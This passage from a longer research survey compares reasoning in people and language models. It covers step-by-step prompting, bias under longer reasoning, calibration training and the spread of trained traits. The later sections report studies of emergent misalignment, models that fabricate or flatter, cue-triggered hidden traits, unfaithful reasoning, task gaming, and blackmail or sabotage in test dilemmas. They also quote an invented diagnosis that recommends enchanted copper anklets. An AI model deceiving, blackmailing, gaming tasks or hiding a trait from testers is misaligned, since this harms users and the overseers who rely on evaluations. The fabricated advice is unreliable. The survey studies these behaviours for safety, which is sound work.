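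ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning, but it didn't depend on doing so. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4 fell only from 95 to 88 percent correct. In this respect, ChatGPT resembled the people in Bago and De Neys's studies whose first answer was already right.

One explanation for ChatGPT's success is that its training data included many similar problems. GPT-3's success on problems like the one about widgets rose from 2 to 92 percent when it was given two solved examples, but those problems can be solved by repeating a number from the question. Familiarity is a less likely explanation for ChatGPT's success on 50 varied questions with a false assumption, like the one about Moses and the ark. GPT-3 identified the false assumption in 18 percent of them and ChatGPT-4 in 88 percent.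 Instructing GPT-3 to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions raised its rate to 54 percent.

Greater size probably doesn't explain the change either, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training davinci-003 further for conversation. Models of that period also didn't always err as people do. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that, on a range of classic reasoning tasks, no model showed a human-like bias in more than 21.7 percent of its answers.

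### Models that reason unasked

How much a step-by-step prompt helps now depends on whether a model already writes out steps without one. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on GSM8K in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. The step-by-step sentence from 2022 raised the score of Llama 3.1, which often gives its answer first, from 67.3 to 81.4 percent. The other two models usually write out steps anyway, and their scores rose by only 2.3 points each, from 83.8 to 86.1 and from 88.6 to 90.9.

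One of Llama's failures shows why the order of reasoning and answer still matters. Asked how much water was in a mixture of two drinks, it began with the wrong answer, "16 liters". It then worked out the correct figure, 15, but continued with faulty calculations until it was back at 16, so its steps ended up supporting the answer it had already given.

Worked examples have lost even more of their value. Mathstral, a mathematics model, scored at most 74.2 percent with examples from the problem set, almost 10 points below its score without examples. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating someone else's style distracts a model from the problem. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that recent models seemed largely to ignore examples and did no better with them than with a plain step-by-step prompt, even when a stronger model had written the examples.

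Developers now give similar advice. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to its earlier reasoning models, says that the prompt "think step by step" is unnecessary and can make answers worse. Users can instead set how much effort a model puts into reasoning, but according to OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5, high effort can lead to overthinking and needless searching when instructions conflict or don't make clear when to stop.

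Some models also determine whether to reason about a request and for how long, as Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes for Claude. Sensitivity to occasion therefore matters for these models too. A model might reason too little about a problem with a tempting answer because the problem looks easy, as it did to the people who told Frederick that a ball costs 10 cents. Researchers could test this by comparing how long a model reasons about matched problems with and without a tempting answer.

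### Longer reasoning and cognitive bias

If reasoning helps models the way deliberation is thought to help people, more of it should reduce bias. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested this with 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with a feature that shouldn't affect the answer, such as an arbitrary number. Models answered on a 7- or 11-point scale.

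The study used seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. It compared each reasoning model with a similar model that answers directly, or with the same model when its reasoning was off. Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning and repeated each test ten times, for a total of 12,350 calls to the models. The bias score was

s = k × (average choice with the feature − average choice without it) / (n − 1),

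where n is the number of options and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If an arbitrary high number moves a model's average choice from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, its score is 1.6 / 10 = 0.16.

Reasoning models were not reliably less biased than the models they were paired with. Ignoring the direction of the shift, their scores averaged 0.031 higher (p = .157), with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Direct-answering models from three of the four developers averaged between 0.24 and 0.29, so the interval is consistent with at most a very small average benefit on scenarios like these, although a benefit for one bias could be hidden by harm for another.

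More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias either. The limits on reasoning tokens did not closely match how many the models used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 to 620 tokens when reasoning was on, GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens each model actually used, and found that no model became significantly less biased as it used more.

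The table shows the average scores of all seven models.

| Bias | Typical human tendency | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards an arbitrary number | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Framing | Choices change with positive or negative wording | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Escalation of commitment | People persist with a failing course they have invested in | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
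| Confirmation | People favour evidence for what they already think | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.59 | −0.91 to 0.03 |
| Availability | Easily recalled events seem more common | −0.04 | −0.07 to 0.01 |

Only anchoring went in the human direction. Framing went in the opposite direction, and only these two results remained significant after correcting for testing six biases. With five scenarios per bias, the other results were too uncertain to establish.

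Kraishan notes that someone who chose the option with the best average outcome would produce the same reversal seen in the loss aversion result. The measure of total bias may therefore count some sensible choices as errors, which would make any benefit from reasoning harder to detect.

Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before they answered. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but the result just missed statistical significance (p = .057). With only five scenarios, a test that counts only the direction of each change cannot give a p-value below .063. The average reduction was 0.015, or about 9 percent of the anchoring effect, and only five of the seven models showed it. The instruction is easy enough to add that it is worth testing on more scenarios, but it would leave most of the bias in place.

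The study has other limits. Its models were roughly one to two years old by late 2026, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario. Much longer reasoning by stronger models might work better. The DeepSeek and Qwen comparisons also used separately trained models, which could differ in more than reasoning.

### Why reasoning may help with some biases

Other research suggests that reasoning may help models resist framing. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases in *The Bias is in the Details* and found biased answers in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases, depending on the model. According to Kraishan, two reasoning models in that study, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models but showed no comparable advantage on the other biases.

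The two studies may be compatible, because Knipper and colleagues counted only answers that showed the human bias. A model that overcorrected would look resistant in their study but biased in Kraishan's.

Calculation can sometimes remove framing bias too. In one of Knipper and colleagues' examples, one surgeon has an 11 percent mortality rate and another an 83 percent success rate. A model that writes out 100 − 11 = 89 can work out that the first surgeon has the better record. There is no similar calculation for how far to discount an arbitrary number. This difference would fit Sprague and colleagues' finding that steps mostly help with mathematics and logic, but nobody has tested it directly across biases.

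Instructions that warn about bias have similarly uneven effects. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on three models that do not reason at length before answering. The instructions greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose the first option in a list, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on problems involving anchoring and similar biases. A model can follow an instruction to ignore the order of options fairly directly, but a warning about anchoring doesn't provide the right estimate.

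### Induced reflection in people and models

An instruction can prompt reflection in both people and models. GPT-3 identified three times as many false assumptions when told to look for them, much as people did better on trick questions after Isler and colleagues trained them. Both the people and the model were prompted to reflect, so their improvement doesn't show what they would do without prompting.

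General encouragement to reason helped the language models of 2022 more than it helps people. In a study by Isler and colleagues, people told to rely on reason did no better than the controls, probably because the instruction gave them no new way to find the mistake. "Let's think step by step" led the early models to write out results they could then work from. Models that already write out steps gain much less from the prompt.

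Extra thinking also helps only if it addresses the right problem. A compulsory 20-second wait did not help people answer trick questions, and using more tokens did not reliably reduce bias in Kraishan's models.

Models may be worse than people at using feedback about their mistakes, though the evidence is indirect. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new CRT problems without copying existing ones. Of the 256 first attempts, 59 were valid. The models then had to explain what was wrong with each failed problem and try again, which raised the average share of valid problems from 23 to 44 percent. But the new attempt repeated the original fault in about 81 percent of the cases where the researchers had classified that fault. Models marketed for their reasoning showed no advantage.

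People did improve when Meyer and colleagues told them which CRT problems they had got wrong, but comparing them with the models isn't fair, because solving a problem is easier than inventing one. A better test would give people and models the same problem-writing task and the same feedback.

The clearest difference between people and models is how long an instruction's effect lasts. People can remember an instruction and apply it later, and Morewedge's training game still reduced bias two months after people played it. An instruction in a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters. Its effect ends with the conversation unless the software supplies the instruction again, so a model's compliance is no evidence that it has a lasting inclination to do what the instruction says.

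A model that writes out steps without being asked has something closer to a thinking disposition. But writing out steps is different from questioning an answer, as Llama's return to 16 liters shows. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* found that ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 rated deliberation above intuition about as strongly as people did, though this approval is little evidence of how either model reasons.

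Written reasoning may not reveal what produced the answer. Kraishan cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which models justified answers without mentioning the cues that had influenced them. In a later study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models mentioned the hints that had changed their answers less than half the time. People's reports of how they reasoned can be just as unreliable. It is safer to judge reflection in both models and people by whether their answers change when they should and stay the same when only an irrelevant detail has changed.

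## Training language models in calibration and self-checking

Developers can train a language model to state its confidence more accurately, and part of the improvement carries over to questions unlike those it was trained on. The ability to tell true claims from false ones carries over much less. Training for long reasoning makes models correct themselves and express doubt far more often, but doing so is only loosely related to whether their answers are correct.

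### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. It can answer 60 correctly and can only guess at random on the other 40. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets about 10 of them right and scores about 70, because wrong answers lose no points.

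According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the vast majority of evaluations grade answers simply as right or wrong. Two well-known exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, don't offer "I don't know" as an option. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models continue to state falsehoods confidently because developers optimize them to do well on tests graded this way.

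A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs c points, a model with probability p of being right gains p − c(1 − p) points on average by answering, and nothing by declining. Answering is then worthwhile only if

p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, when it is more than 75 percent sure. On the test above, a 3-point penalty would give the guesser 70 − 3 × 30 = −20 points, while the model that declines would still score 60. An examiner can therefore choose a confidence level, state it in the instructions and set the penalty to match.

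Leading models already differ widely in how often they guess, so training can probably change this habit even while most tests reward guessing. But developers publish little about calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent models. They also note that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training, and that common kinds of post-training worsen their calibration.

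### Rewarding honest confidence

A penalty with a single threshold teaches a model only whether to answer. To teach it to state how likely it is to be right, researchers use a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the claim has a probability q of being true, the average score is

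q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says, so the score is lowest when p equals q.

Suppose 70 percent of a certain kind of claim are true. A model that assigns each of these claims a probability of 70 percent has an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Assigning 100 percent or 50 percent gives worse scores, 0.30 and 0.25. If the score were the plain difference instead of its square, 100 percent would score 0.30 and 70 percent would score 0.42, so the model would score better by overstating its confidence.

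In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward is 1 minus the Brier score, training raises the stated probability after each true claim and lowers it after each false one, with larger changes the further that probability was from the outcome. Over many similar claims, of which 70 percent are true, these changes balance when the stated probability is 70 percent.

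A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. If half of the claims are true, a model that always assigns a probability of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, but its answers don't help distinguish true claims from false ones.

### Scientific evidence in an unfamiliar field

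*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested models on hypotheses from three fields of biology. A typical hypothesis was that a particular drug makes a particular gene more active in one line of cancer cells. The model received up to 16 results from other experiments, some relevant and some not, and gave the probability that a direct test had supported the hypothesis. The direct tests supported half of the hypotheses in each field.

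Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were fairly good at telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Given one of each, they assigned the higher probability to the supported one about three-quarters of the time. But their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by assigning 50 percent to every hypothesis.

Igoe and colleagues then used a Brier reward to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and its score improved from 0.334 to 0.193. Before training, its probabilities moved about eight times too far in log-odds after each new result, and training brought these changes close to the right size. A version that reasoned in writing before answering did slightly worse, at 0.207, which fits the earlier finding that written steps mostly help with calculation.

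To see whether the improvement carried over, Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two fields and tested it on the third. This version gave its probability through an added numerical output instead of in words. In the table, 100 percent would mean the model improved as much as one trained on all three fields.

| Field left out of training | Calibration gain kept | Discrimination gain kept | Brier score |
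|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of drugs on genes | 86% | 10% | 0.254 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 64% | 0% | 0.234 |
| Genetic variants and human traits | 58% | −7% | 0.299 |

Most of the calibration gain carried over, but essentially none of the discrimination gain did. This makes sense if telling true hypotheses from false ones depends on knowing the field. In two of the three fields, the model still did no better than always saying "50 percent" would have.

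Even the calibration result may be narrower than it looks, because the model could have learned only that about half of the hypotheses in this kind of task are true, which also happened to be true in the new field. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and found that telling untrained models to start from 50 percent modestly improved their calibration. A better test would use a field in which only a tenth of the hypotheses are true. A model that had learned only the base rate would be far too confident there.

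The training also did not help when Igoe and colleagues asked models which hidden experimental result would be most informative. The model trained with the Brier reward chose no better than the others. A trained model's probabilities did help when a separate program used them to calculate how much each experiment was likely to reveal.

### Confidence across ten datasets

A model's stated confidence can also match how consistently it gives the same answer. If a model names the same city in nine out of ten attempts at a question, its stated confidence should be about 90 percent, even if the city is wrong. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) call this faithful calibration in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They trained four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions from PopQA and tested them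 on ten datasets that included mathematics and science.

The models gave a confidence score for each sentence they wrote, and earned most of their reward when these scores matched their consistency. Each model also predicted what share of its scores would match. Among answers whose scores already matched better than average, training gave extra weight to those with accurate predictions. The weight was

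2 − (predicted share − actual share)².

When a model predicted 0.9, the weight was 1.99 if the actual share was 0.8 and 1.64 if it was 0.3.

The table shows how faithful the two largest models' confidence scores were, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The last column gives the average across the nine datasets that Liu and colleagues did not use in this training.

| Model | Training | PopQA | Other nine datasets |
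|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | Reward alone | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| | Reward with extra weight | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Reward alone | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| | Reward with extra weight | 0.85 | 0.83 |

With the reward alone, Qwen3 became much better on PopQA but somewhat worse on the other datasets. With the extra weight, it improved about as much on the other datasets as on PopQA. How researchers train the habit can therefore determine whether it carries over to other datasets. Liu and colleagues got similar results with the extra weight when they trained on mathematics problems or unanswerable questions instead.

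The transfer is impressive for such small models, although an earlier stage of training had already taught them to write confidence scores in a range of tasks. Faithful confidence doesn't guarantee accurate confidence. Llama's Brier score, which here compares the model's consistency with its accuracy, was worse with the extra weight (0.26) than without it (0.20).

### Knowing an answer or recognizing a hard question

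A well-calibrated model may only have learned which questions are hard, in which case its calibration would fail once its knowledge changed. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested this with versions of three open models saved at different stages of pretraining. They trained confidence estimates on early versions and tested them on later ones.

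The most informative questions were those that one version of a model answered correctly and another got wrong. Confidence based only on how hard a question looks would be the same for both answers. On these questions, confidence estimates trained on early versions consistently did worse than those trained on the later versions, even when the two did about equally well on the full set. Some apparent self-knowledge is therefore probably recognition of hard questions. Training on several versions at once helped, perhaps because it favours signals that remain useful as the model's knowledge changes.

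Training a model in one kind of calibration can also harm other abilities. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to produce random numbers with stated probabilities. This kind of calibration concerns how often a model gives each answer rather than how confident it is. The skill carried over to kinds of distribution not used in training and to requests such as naming a random city, but some models became worse at arithmetic.

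### More self-correction and doubt

Training for long reasoning changes how models check themselves, even when nobody asks for a confidence score. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with models without this training. They tested 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on six sets of problems covering logic, mathematics, specialist knowledge and images. They then used GPT-4o to identify which of nine behaviours appeared in each of 15,282 responses, including the written reasoning.

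For each behaviour, Nyandwi and colleagues calculated the difference

P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent).

The table shows four of the behaviours. The first two columns of figures are for a set of mathematics problems. The third gives the difference in accuracy across all text-only responses, and the last gives the difference for repeated attempts at the same question by one reasoning model.

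| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Other models | Accuracy difference (points) | Same question (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Testing hypotheses | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing doubt | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Confidence that matches the reasoning | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Reasoning models corrected themselves, tested hypotheses and expressed doubt several times as often as other models on all six problem sets. Well-calibrated confidence correlated with correct answers far more strongly than any of these three behaviours did, but it was about equally common in both kinds of model.

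These habits can appear before any reinforcement learning. Nyandwi and colleagues also examined two versions of the open model OLMo 3 that had been trained only on example answers. The version trained on examples of long reasoning corrected itself in 34.5 percent of responses, and the other did so in 1 percent. Imitation may therefore be enough to produce self-correction, whether or not self-correction helps.

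### Why the association is not causal

If a model expresses doubt more often on hard questions, doubt can appear to reduce accuracy even when it has no effect. Suppose a model attempts an easy question 100 times, answering correctly in 90 percent of attempts and expressing doubt in 10 percent. It also attempts a hard question 100 times, answering correctly in 30 percent and expressing doubt in 80 percent. If doubt has no effect on accuracy for either question, the attempts with doubt will be right 37 percent of the time overall, compared with 79 percent for those without it.

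Nyandwi and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same problem. They had a small reasoning model attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, then compared attempts with and without each behaviour, such as doubt or self-correction. Doubt was no longer associated with worse answers. Self-correction looked more useful than it had in comparisons across problems, probably because a model has more mistakes to correct on hard problems.

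Even on the same question, some attempts start well and others badly. An attempt that is going well may lead to both justified confidence and the right answer, without the confidence contributing to the answer.

Another problem is that GPT-4o saw the correct answer while judging whether each response's confidence was well matched. Of the text-only responses it marked as well matched, 99.6 percent were correct. That is implausibly high, because a suitably hesitant model should often be wrong. GPT-4o gave this mark to only 0.6 percent of wrong answers. The mark does reflect more than correctness, since GPT-4o gave it to only 3.4 percent of answers that were right by luck. But the 79.6-point difference surely exaggerates how much good calibration matters, and the same-question comparison has the same flaw.

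The finding that reasoning training did not improve this kind of confidence is better supported. GPT-4o rated confidence as well matched in 82 percent of the reasoning models' correct answers and 88 percent of the other models' correct answers.

An experiment that varied a model's prompts comes closer to testing cause and effect. Nyandwi and colleagues told one reasoning model to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, use the right concepts for the subject and notice missing information. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 84.8 to 90.6 percent. When they told it to express doubt at every step, accuracy fell to 80.2 percent. But the first prompt raised the model's score for matching confidence to reasoning by only 3.4 points, so most of the benefit may have come from the other instructions.

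How much checking helps also depends on the task. When GPT-4o found a fault in the reasoning on a mathematics problem, reasoning models reached the right answer 41 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for other models. On a set of logic problems, reasoning models reached the right answer in 11 percent of such cases, compared with 25 percent for other models, and they also did worse overall. A model can have a general habit of checking itself that helps only on some problems.

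Nyandwi and colleagues could count only what the models wrote, which may not reflect how the models reached their answers. Training could therefore increase the number of written self-corrections without making a model check its work more.

### How far the habits carry over

Stating well-calibrated confidence is the habit with the best evidence of transfer. In open models of up to 8 billion parameters, it transferred from one set of factual questions to mathematics and science. In a 30-billion-parameter model, it transferred between fields of biology, but only when the question format and the share of true hypotheses stayed the same. Improvements in discrimination did not transfer between those fields.

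Reasoning models correct themselves on many kinds of problem, but their developers probably trained them on many kinds too, so this doesn't show that learning to self-correct on one task carries over to others. To find out, researchers would have to train a model to check itself in one subject and test whether it also does so in others.

The calibration studies also asked for confidence directly, much as Perkins and Tishman told pupils what to look for in a story, so they could not show whether a model detects without prompting that a claim needs checking. Most studies of people have the same gap, with a few exceptions such as the business case experiment. To test this in models, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one with a reward for calibration and one without, and give both a sales report containing a doubtful explanation. If calibration training had produced a broader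 disposition, the first copy would look up the other branches more often without a reminder. Researchers should test leading models as well as small ones, because none of these transfer experiments trained a leading commercial model.

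## How widely a trained trait spreads in a language model

Training a language model on one narrow behaviour can change how it behaves elsewhere. For example, a model trained to invent medical facts may also invent facts about cars. How far a trait spreads depends on what the training examples imply about the character giving the answers, and on whether they tie the trait to a particular context. Most of the evidence concerns bad behaviour or ethical conduct, so it is much less clear whether careful thinking spreads in the same way.

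### The persona selection model

During pretraining, a language model learns to continue text by many kinds of people and characters, from physicists to villains in novels. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. When a user asks a chatbot a question, the language model continues the dialogue with what the Assistant would probably say. All three authors work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and credit the idea to earlier writers.

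This account predicts how a trained behaviour will spread. If training rewards response y to request x, it should make the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give that response. In the simplest version, training works like Bayes' rule. If P(c) is the weight of character c before a training example, its weight afterwards is

P(c | x, y) = P(c) × P(y | x, c) / P(y | x),

where P(y | x) is the average probability of the response across all characters. This assumes that the request alone is no evidence about the character.

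Suppose a user asks for ordinary code and the training answer contains a hidden security flaw. The table uses imaginary figures.

| Character | Weight before | Chance of writing the flaw | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 90% | 1% | 24% |
| Careless | 8% | 20% | 43% |
| Malicious | 2% | 60% | 32% |

A second similar example would raise the malicious character's weight to 69 percent. Since a malicious character does harm outside programming too, the change should show up in conversations about other subjects. But if the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a class on computer security, all three characters might comply equally often. The weights would then stay the same, and the model's behavior on other subjects should not change.

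Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains. They think it is somewhat too strong to say that training only changes how much weight existing characters get, and they cite a study in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They also describe views of what lies behind the Assistant, ranging from a language model that has no goals and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, to one that has its own goals and only plays the part. They expect that much more post-training could make the account less accurate, although they did not notice this in 2025.

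One test by Marks and colleagues is some evidence against the idea that trained traits belong only to the Assistant. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and one it avoids. In one example, the model chose the outcome leading to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other outcome 1 percent of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote for the user as well as for the Assistant. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations do much to settle the question.

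The account is also hard to refute, because its proponents count human-like behaviour as evidence for it but explain many errors that people would not make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, as a language model playing its character badly.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of a trait spreading widely is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to bad conduct in many other situations. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then sometimes wrote in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people or take over the world.

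Other researchers found an internal feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training of this kind. Strengthening or weakening the feature changed how much the model misbehaved. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, which suggests that the narrow training drew on a type of character already represented in the model.

Trained traits sometimes spread in ways that common sense would not predict. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also produced some misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. People who like odd music are not obviously more malicious than others. To predict such a result, researchers would need to know which traits a model associates with each other. Otherwise, the persona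 account risks being circular, like explaining good reasoning by a disposition to reason well.

### Sycophantic and fabricating characters

A study of characters trained in one field and tested in others comes closer to thinking dispositions. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, worked with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B:

1. They took 6,000 users' questions from each of three fields: health, career development and car maintenance.
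2. They had GPT-5 answer the questions as one of three characters. The sycophantic character flattered users and agreed with them, the fabricating character confidently made things up, and the evil character wanted to cause harm.
3. They trained copies of the two models on one character's answers in one field.
4. They tested the copies in the other fields. Another model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

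Both models showed all three traits outside the field of training. Sycophancy and fabrication scored much higher across fields than evil did, though Su and colleagues show these scores only in a chart, without exact figures. Training on the evil character left the models' scores on a broad academic exam almost unchanged, so it seems to have changed the models' tendencies more than their abilities.

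The fabricating character is the closest of the three to an epistemic trait. In one training example, the character told a user whose ankle hurt after cold showers that they had "Thermal Vascular Dysrhythmia" and should wear enchanted copper anklets. Learning only false facts about ankles would not explain why the model also invented facts about cars, so this training seems to have taught a general way of answering.

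The sycophantic character is harder to interpret. Its answer about the ankle praised the user lavishly but gave much the same medical advice as an ordinary answer. The training also combined flattery with agreement, so the study can't show that learning one leads to the other. Other research has found that the two are separable inside a model.

Good epistemic habits may not spread as easily, for two reasons. First, all three fields involved similar requests for advice, and every training answer showed an extreme version of the trait. Second, a model can fabricate equally well on any subject because fabrication requires no knowledge. Improvements in telling true claims from false ones, which does require knowledge, did not transfer between fields of biology.

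Training on errors alone had narrower effects. When Su and colleagues trained the same models on incorrect advice without a malicious character, the models showed almost no intent to harm. The persona account is consistent with this, because an ignorant character also gives bad advice. But Marks and colleagues use incorrect medical answers as an example of training that does lead to harmful behaviour elsewhere, so the account does not clearly predict either result.

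### The same answers after a different request

The persona account implies that a behaviour should spread less when the training examples ask for it. Tan and colleagues tested this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A model trained on these answers later used both Spanish and capitals for other questions. When every training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

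The same method, using an instruction that described the bad character, greatly reduced emergent misalignment from the insecure code, the unpopular tastes and a third set of examples in which the model gamed its tasks. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. For the insecure code, a similar instruction that did not mention the flaw did not help, and neither did an irrelevant one.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for other traits. After ordinary training on sycophantic answers, Qwen2.5 7B scored 94.1 out of 100 for sycophancy. When the same instruction requesting sycophancy came before every training answer, the model averaged 5.6 when tested without the instruction. Varying the request among three wordings during training raised that average to 41.1. For an evil character, training with three wordings reduced the score from 91.9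 to 31.5.

The effect depended on what the instruction asked for, as the persona account predicts. Neutral instructions left 95 percent of the evil character's score intact, and random sentences left 97 percent. These results do not fit well with the alternative explanation that the model learned to show the trait whenever any instruction was present.

The behaviour also depended on the prompt. After training with the requesting instructions, most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when Grant and colleagues used a different system prompt, the background instructions that precede a conversation. Tan and colleagues found that some later prompts brought broad misconduct back, even though those prompts did not ask for it. A low score under one prompt therefore does not show that the trait has gone.

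### Traits that depend on a cue

Su and colleagues also showed that training can confine a trait almost completely to replies that follow a particular cue. They trained models on 500 examples in which the user's message contained the cue and the answer showed a bad character. Another 500 examples paired the same questions, without the cue, with ordinary answers. After training, each trait stayed near its original level without the cue and rose sharply with it. Anyone who tested a model only without the cue would have concluded that it was normal.

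This result may differ from Grant and colleagues' result with neutral instructions because the training here included examples without a cue. In their experiment, a neutral instruction preceded every bad answer, and the training included no ordinary answers without it. In the experiment with cues, half of the training taught the model to behave normally when the cue was absent. Such contrast probably helps a model learn when a trait applies.

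Developers could accidentally train a model to express uncertainty in some contexts but not others. Suppose post-training rewards the model for stating uncertainty in conversations about health but for guessing confidently on quiz questions. The model could learn to express doubt when a request looks like a health question, without learning to match its confidence to the evidence in general.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

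Anthropic has studied whether good conduct can spread as bad conduct does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 did so, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma.

| Additional training | Amount (million tokens) | Misconduct |
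|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Training the model on thousands of examples of the right action in similar situations had only a modest effect, even on the test the examples resembled. Training close to the test also didn't improve results on separate automated audits of the model's behaviour. The model did best on the audits after training on the small set of examples in which it gave advice, although the user faced the dilemma in those examples.

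A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same weakness. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with broader methods.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasons. To produce the advice, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Training on advice that had not been rewritten left misconduct at 19 percent. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it may also have improved the answers in other ways.

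Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. But the model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a model can learn what a character is like without fully adopting it.

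### One set of examples, two lessons

A companion study on open models shows why the reasons given for a trait could affect how it spreads. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) started with documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the preferences by a concern for affordability, and another on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. They then trained both copies on the same statements of those preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

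Li and colleagues then used the method to reduce misconduct by models acting as company email agents. Training first on documents about a set of principles, and then on simple conversations that followed them, reduced misconduct from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3 32B. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48 and 14 percent, respectively. With much more training data, this simpler method matched the first on Qwen3.

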